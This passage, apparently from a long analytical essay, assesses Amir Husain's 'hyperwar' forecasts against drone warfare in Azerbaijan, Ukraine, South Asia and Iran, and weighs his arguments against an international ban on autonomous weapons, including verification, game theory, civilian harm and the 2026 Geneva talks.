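The price gap narrows further when the aircraft are compared by how many missiles they can carry. By Husain's count, a helicopter carries up to 16 anti-tank missiles and a TB2 carries two. Eight TB2s could therefore carry the helicopter's full load, for $16 million at his price but about $90 million at Poland's. He was right that drones are cheaper, but he exaggerated the difference. The drones also have advantages besides price, since Husain credits the TB2 with 24 hours in the air against two and a half for a helicopter, and no crew dies when the enemy shoots one down.

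### Four wars

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Husain describes TB2 drones working with loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, to destroy air-defence missiles, armour and infantry. He says pilots flew the TB2s from hundreds of miles away, possibly from Turkey, so his strongest example of drones winning a war is one of remote control. It also gives little support to his forecast about small, rich states, because Azerbaijan had about three times Armenia's population as well as more money.

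Ukraine offers far more evidence. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* covers the war up to mid-2025. By then small drones were spotting vehicles for the artillery to hit, dropping grenades through tank hatches and flying into individual soldiers. Both armies had given up large armoured advances and moved in small groups, often on foot. At sea, Ukrainian drone boats devastated Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and in May 2025 drone boats armed with missiles shot down two Russian fighter jets.

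In the war in Ukraine, AI helped drones take off, land and identify targets, and some Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target already chosen for them and finish the attack alone. One brigade reported a "machine-only ground assault". But people still supervised the targeting, and the final lock-on was meant to counter Russian jamming, not to decide faster than a person could. At their fastest, Ukrainian units destroyed a target just over 30 seconds after detecting it, but the war as a whole had settled into a stalemate.

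*Rise of Invisible Battlefields and Hyperwar in the Digital Age* (Aslam, 2026) applies Husain and Allen's term "hyperwar" to the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Indian drones attacked air-defence sites, and both countries used ballistic missiles. But Aslam's main evidence for a new kind of war is that crewed Pakistani jets shot down six Indian aircraft with long-range Chinese missiles. The figure is Pakistan's, and India later admitted losing aircraft but rejected the number. The fighting was brief, but the two governments decided when to start and stop it. They also kept it below the nuclear threshold, as they had in 1999, before either could have relied on modern AI.

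The American war with Iran in 2026 comes closest to what Husain and Allen described. QOSHE's *The First AI War* (2026), a repost of a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports almost 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 5,500 in the first ten days. Planners used Palantir's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude, to find patterns in intelligence and rank targets. The United States also used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Each LUCAS costs about $35,000 to make, compared with $2.4 million or more for a Tomahawk cruise missile, which carries a much larger warhead. Iran retaliated with its own drones, which allegedly killed six American service members in Kuwait and hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

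Much of the speed seems to have come from preparation. Strikes averaged about 75 an hour for the first half-day and about 20 an hour for the rest of the ten days. A planning system that could find new targets as fast as aircraft could hit them might have kept up the first rate, although the supply of worthwhile targets, aircraft and weapons would also have shrunk. The strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, relied partly on footage that hackers had been collecting from Tehran's cameras for years. AI seems to have made the analysis much quicker, but the commentary describes these systems as decision support, meaning they advised commanders.

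### Machine speed, or cheap drones and human pilots?

In Ukraine, armies often worked to keep people in the loop. If decisions at machine speed explained these results, they should have been trying to remove people from it. When jamming cut the radio links to their drones, both sides began flying some on fibre-optic cables up to 10 kilometres long to keep the pilots connected. Autonomy would have solved the same problem, and Ukraine used it for the last part of some flights, but neither army trusted it to do the whole job.

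Cost and numbers have mattered more. Feldstein and Ford (2025), in *The Digital in War*, attribute much of Ukraine's success to "good enough" weapons that are cheap, expendable and quick to change. They find the same pattern in Myanmar, where rebels built drones from 3D-printed frames and old agricultural machines. Their pilots were young volunteers who had learned from YouTube and online chat groups. The rebels did serious damage until the junta imported better drones, trained its own crews and kept control of the air.

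Speed mattered in these wars, but over weeks rather than milliseconds. CSIS quotes Nick Reynolds, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, as saying that technology in Ukraine has a "six week learning cycle". One side finds a way to jam a drone, and the other finds a way around it. Once AI became good at spotting armoured vehicles, Russian troops began moving supplies by donkey. This is a kind of OODA loop, but engineers and soldiers run it. It also helps explain why so much innovation has produced few decisive victories, since an advantage rarely lasts long enough to win with.

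Recent wars best support Husain and Allen's looser 2018 account of hyperwar, which counts AI that only advises commanders. Iran and Gaza both fit that account. CSIS reports that Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year by hand, while a system called Gospel could suggest more than 100 a day. Analysts had to approve the suggestions, but one admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". A person was formally in the loop but hardly made the decision. Husain did not anticipate this in his forecast about the trigger, because he treated human control as something an army either keeps or gives up by degrees. He did not allow for it to remain formally in place after people had stopped exercising it.

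None of these wars was between two heavily automated armies, so they cannot rule out hyperwar between, say, the United States and China. But they are evidence against Husain's 2017 statement that hyperwar was already "here".

### What the Pentagon is buying

Husain has pointed to American policy as confirmation. In "Hyperwar Ascendant", which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that the OODA loop was collapsing and cited Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" within 18 to 24 months.

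The Pentagon gave a different reason for the programme. Akhavi and Malley, in the Quincy Institute's magazine *Responsible Statecraft*, quote its aim of helping to "overcome China's advantage in mass", which concerns numbers and has little to do with faster decisions. The programme also had difficulty delivering those numbers. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds, and the Pentagon handed the work to a new group.

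The Pentagon's next attempt is larger: an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, while the armed forces were still struggling to buy cheap drones in bulk (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". According to a memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants Congress to pass legislation for it. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs.

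The command's stated purpose is closer to Husain's argument about price than to the hyperwar its name suggests. He was early in telling the Pentagon that it bought too few weapons at too high a cost, and the Pentagon now agrees.

### Verdicts

| Forecast | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People make almost no decisions in combat | Not yet | People still choose or approve most targets, though sometimes in seconds |
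| Small, rich states gain power | Not yet | Azerbaijan outnumbered Armenia, and the Emirates' wealth did not keep Iranian drones out |
| Insurgents use cheap autonomy | Partly | Myanmar's rebels had cheap drones, but volunteers flew them |
| Nuclear powers act more freely | Too vague to judge | India and Pakistan had already fought below the nuclear threshold in 1999 |
| Old aircraft return as autonomous systems | Partly | China's conversions came before the forecast, and AI-flown F-16s are still test aircraft |
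| Training counts for less | Partly | Amateurs flew drones well in Myanmar, but Ukraine's operators must learn meteorology and much else |
| Poorly defended ships become vulnerable | Borne out | Cheap drone boats devastated the Black Sea Fleet, which was better armed than the ships Husain had in mind |
| Aircraft carriers become vulnerable | Too vague to judge | Husain asked whether carriers would stay safe, but gave no date or measure |
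| A person still pulls the trigger | Borne out so far | Human approval remains usual, but "may" and "foreseeable" make the forecast hard to get wrong |

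## Husain's case against banning autonomous weapons

In August 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies published an open letter about autonomous weapons, addressed to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss such weapons in Geneva. Elon Musk signed it, and so did Husain, according to G.I. Jobs' *Tech Execs Warn of The Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*. But Husain told the news site RealClearDefense that a blanket ban was "unworkable and unenforceable".

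He could hold both positions because the founders never explicitly asked for a ban. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they warn of wars "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", which is close to Husain's description of hyperwar. They ask governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but don't say how. The call for a ban came in a press release, *Killer robots* (2017), from UNSW, the Australian university where the letter's organiser, Toby Walsh, was a professor. In *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, Simonite (2017) called the resulting headlines misleading. Husain likewise said in C4ISRNET's *Experts call for public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2017) that the letter called only for more debate.

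Amir Husain probably signed the letter, since both news reports call him a signatory, but his name is missing from the published lists of signatories. One copy lists a "Zaib Husain, founder & CEO of SparkCognition", which was Amir Husain's job. The Future of Life Institute's copy (2017) lists Zaib Husain with a different company, Makerarm. The organisers may have merged two entries and later corrected only the company.

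The letter's call to prevent an arms race is harder to reconcile with his views. In January 2018 he told WhoWhatWhy that the race had already begun, and he wanted the United States to compete harder. His company also had a defence business.

### Can a treaty ban a use of software?

Husain's main argument against a ban is that AI development is hard to detect. Satellites can pick up the earthmoving and huge buildings needed for a nuclear reactor, but AI developers work on laptops, so "you won't know what somebody's working on", he told WhoWhatWhy. In 2021 he added that AI is "a science, much like physics or mathematics". He found it amusing that some officials thought they could ban fully autonomous systems.

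But a treaty can ban a weapon without banning the science behind it, as the ban on chemical weapons did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this ban even covers the wartime use of irritants that many countries let their police use at home. He also recalls that American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because he had concluded that they made America less safe.

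The later history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports Husain's case, though. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a large weapons programme. Software is easier to hide than a germ laboratory. Even GIGA (2026), a German research institute that wants binding law to fill what it calls a regulatory vacuum, says that technology with both civilian and military uses makes traditional arms control obsolete.

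Husain also argued that CCW members had talked for years without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. But the Pentagon had used a workable definition since 2012, and the UN definition that Russell gives is almost identical. Husain himself said the talks were also deadlocked because many of these countries had made advances they did not want to give up.

Russell describes a compromise that a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban considered in 2019. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. He had calculated that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. A size limit would rule out such swarms but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The precedent is the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which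 banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors can't tell from a drone's weight whether a person steers it, so enforcing the limit by weight alone would mean banning small piloted drones too. Armies that depend on those drones, as Ukraine's does, are unlikely to give them up.

### The race as a game

Husain asked whether China and Russia would comply with a ban, and whether anyone would believe them if they said they did. He expected every country to keep working on the weapons in secret, and compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Wendy Anderson, who ran SparkCognition's defence business, told RealClearDefense that even tight restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage.

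Husain's figure of $150 billion in Chinese government spending does not support this argument, because it appears to come from a target for the size of China's AI industry. The argument does not need the figure, since Russell also says that more than a dozen countries are developing autonomous weapons.

The table below shows the dilemma for two states, A and B. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

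| | B keeps humans in the loop | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans in the loop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by removing its humans whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its humans, and 2 instead of 1 if B removes them. The same is true for B, so both states end up with 2 even though both would prefer 3.

Husain takes this to mean that a ban would fail. But the same table explains why both states would want a ban that worked. Cheating is worth one extra point, whatever the other side does. If a cheat gets caught with probability *p* and being caught costs *c* points, restraint pays whenever

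*p* × *c* > 1.

If sanctions and lost trust cost three points, inspectors need to catch only a little more than a third of violations.

Detection can also be slow. Suppose the states play once a year, value each year's result at 90% of the previous year's, and respond to cheating by permanently removing their own humans. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Cheating is worth about 29.4 points if it stays secret for six years and about 30.4 if it stays secret for seven. A state would therefore comply if it expected the other side to find out within six years. The calculation leaves out the chance that the cheating state wins a war before anyone finds out, which is what defence ministries fear most.

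The payoff of 4 for removing humans while a rival keeps them is also open to doubt. Husain warned that removing people too soon would put safety at risk, and both armies in Ukraine made an effort to keep their pilots connected. If the payoff were only 2.5, each state would keep its people for as long as it expected the other to do so. The dilemma is severe only if machine speed brings a large advantage, which recent wars have not yet shown.

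### How would anyone check?

If the advantage is large, Husain's case depends on whether states can verify compliance. On this point he has support from Ryan Gariepy, the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, even though Gariepy was the first to sign the 2017 letter. Gariepy told IEEE Spectrum, in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that he had not found a feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. The difference may be a few lines of code, which an army could install after the inspectors had left.

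Gariepy proposed auditable fail-safes instead, which would record who authorised a machine to take lethal action. He admitted that it was unclear what a single authorisation should cover, such as the release of one weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set time. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has suggested stricter conditions, which the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell endorses (O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*). Under these, an operator must understand the specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to think, and keep the power to call off the attack.

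Such records would help an army investigate its own mistakes, but they would be much less useful between rivals. A government could falsify them, and showing them to an enemy might reveal how the weapon works.

Investigators could also look for violations after an attack, but it is harder to show that no human chose the victim than to show that a drone killed someone. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, apparently without an operator's control. The manufacturer replied that a person has to approve every attack, and the dispute remains unresolved.

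A ban might still influence governments that nobody inspects. Gariepy thought that agreement on the principle could pressure them, and O'Connell argues that a state that breaks a ban at least becomes a lawbreaker. Walsh cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as one of his models. Most countries joined that treaty after 1997, although the United States, Russia and China did not. But in the winter of 2025–26, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it because they feared Russia, as one would expect from Husain's argument.

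### The North Korean submarine

In *The Sentient Machine*, Husain makes his argument from speed through a wargame, which Quional summarises. In the wargame, a North Korean submarine carrying a nuclear missile approaches American territory. Husain argues that a swarm of autonomous undersea vehicles should have the authority to act, because the order might come too late if it had to pass up and down a chain of command.

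The undersea setting strengthens this example, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater and commanders might be unable to give a submerged swarm permission to attack. But a submarine moving at ten knots needs about 18 days to travel 8,000 kilometres, so if the navy detects it early, commanders have plenty of time to deliberate. They could also decide in advance, for example by authorising an attack if the submarine enters a certain area and prepares to launch.

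If a false alarm led the swarm to sink the submarine in peacetime, the attack might start the nuclear war that the swarm was meant to prevent. Husain himself says that people should decide whether to start a war, but in this case the swarm would decide.

Even if someone fully accepts the scenario, it justifies only an exception to a ban. The size limit Russell describes would allow large autonomous submarines and still ban small drones that hunt people.

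### Would machines spare civilians?

A frightened soldier may shoot too soon, but Husain argues that a machine can wait because its owners can accept losing it. Armies could program autonomous weapons to take more risk than the laws of war demand of soldiers, and so kill fewer bystanders. He describes a swarm that looks for one terrorist commander, confirms his identity and kills him with very little explosive. American diplomats in Geneva have similarly claimed that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

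This is his best argument, because if he is right, more people would die under a ban. But the argument depends on what armies choose to program. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine with no operator controlling them. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, including some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians, and says that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

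Husain could correctly answer that these drones lacked the checks he recommends. One strike also can't show whether autonomous drones kill more civilians than piloted ones, which have killed many in Ukraine. But the strike does show that an army can use autonomy without adopting any of his precautions.

Armies may also want a different kind of reliability from the kind that protects civilians. Russell notes that an autonomous weapon that works 80% of the time would be good enough for military purposes, since an army can send three. If failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2% of the time. But an average of 0.6 fail per mission, and in a city a failed drone may fall on someone.

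Russell objects more broadly that Husain's argument assumes armies would use the new weapons as they use drones now. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians per attack but made attacks three times as common, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. The effect of precision also depends on who chooses the targets, since software that can find one terrorist commander could also find every man of military age in a city.

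Human control does not guarantee that civilians will be spared either. On 28 February 2026 an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that the school was still listed as part of a military compound, though it had been separate for years. A machine that checked its target on arrival, as Husain proposes, might have spared the school, but one that relied on the same list would have destroyed it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike, because people ordered it.

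### Distinction and accountability

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to do this, partly because they cannot understand subtle signs of people's intentions. A fighter trying to surrender may look much like one about to shoot. This objection applies less to a weapon that attacks only warships or radars.

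O'Connell goes further, arguing that nobody can predict what a learning program will do, so such weapons may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. Her example is a machine sent to attack members of ISIS that "learns" to attack Iranian protesters. That is a serious worry about weapons that keep learning in the field, but an army can switch off learning before it deploys them. Testers then have a fixed program to examine, though it can still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

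A second legal problem is who is responsible for a mistake. Courts can't put a weapon on trial, and Human Rights Watch says the opacity of these systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers responsible. Supporters of the weapons reply that existing law can hold whoever launches them liable for criminal intent or negligence. That works for a commander who uses a drone he knows to be unreliable, but less well if the drone passed every reasonable test and then killed a family for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

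O'Connell's remaining objection is that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to take a life. Evidence that machines kill fewer civilians can't refute this, but people who care mainly about the number of deaths will not find the objection decisive.

### What Husain would do instead

Although he opposes a ban, Husain told C4ISRNET that all weapons, crewed or not, must comply with the laws of armed conflict, and that anyone who fields a system that breaks them must be punished under international law. He also wants more investment in "safe, explainable, and transparent AI".

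Husain's objection to a ban also applies to his appeal to existing law. If China and Russia can't be trusted to obey a new treaty, it is unclear why they would obey the old ones or hand over their officers for trial. He could reply that a massacre is easier to detect than the writing of code. That is a good argument against a ban on developing autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against a ban on using them, because their use leaves evidence too. August Cole, who contributed to the *Hyperwar* collection, also thinks a ban is unrealistic, but he conceded that an international legal and ethical framework might be "a taller order" than a ban.

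Explainable AI is the more promising part of the proposal. If a weapon could reliably explain why it chose a target, courts could assign blame more easily and Gariepy's audits would be more useful. Progress on Husain's alternative would therefore also make a ban easier to enforce. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from GCSP, a policy centre in Geneva, also favours strict testing and governance over outright bans. It argues that strictness is needed because AI weapons will share the unpredictable failures of self-driving cars.

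### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Husain's latest known remarks on a ban are in the 2021 article. No remarks by him from 2025 or 2026 have come to light, although the dispute has become much more heated since 2021.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon had apparently just dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that no American company had received that designation before,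 and that President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

Husain had warned that a country which held back alone would lose out to its rivals. Anthropic held back alone and OpenAI got the contract, which supports his view that voluntary restraint is fragile. It also supports a common rule, because Anthropic would not have lost the contract to OpenAI if the law had required both companies to refuse.

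The clash may also have drawn attention away from a more immediate risk. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. The Minab strike had more to do with bad data than with autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to those weapons would not address such failures.

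### Geneva, November 2026

Early in 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain (CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). In November, the CCW's 128 members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year.

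The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says the talks on a binding treaty broke down on 21 November. Members agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. According to *自律型兵器* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States as reluctant too.

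Husain was right that the countries with the most advanced weapons would resist a ban. Their resistance supports his claim that a ban is "unworkable", at least in a forum where each of them has a veto. His claim that a ban is "unenforceable" remains untested because there has not yet been one to enforce.
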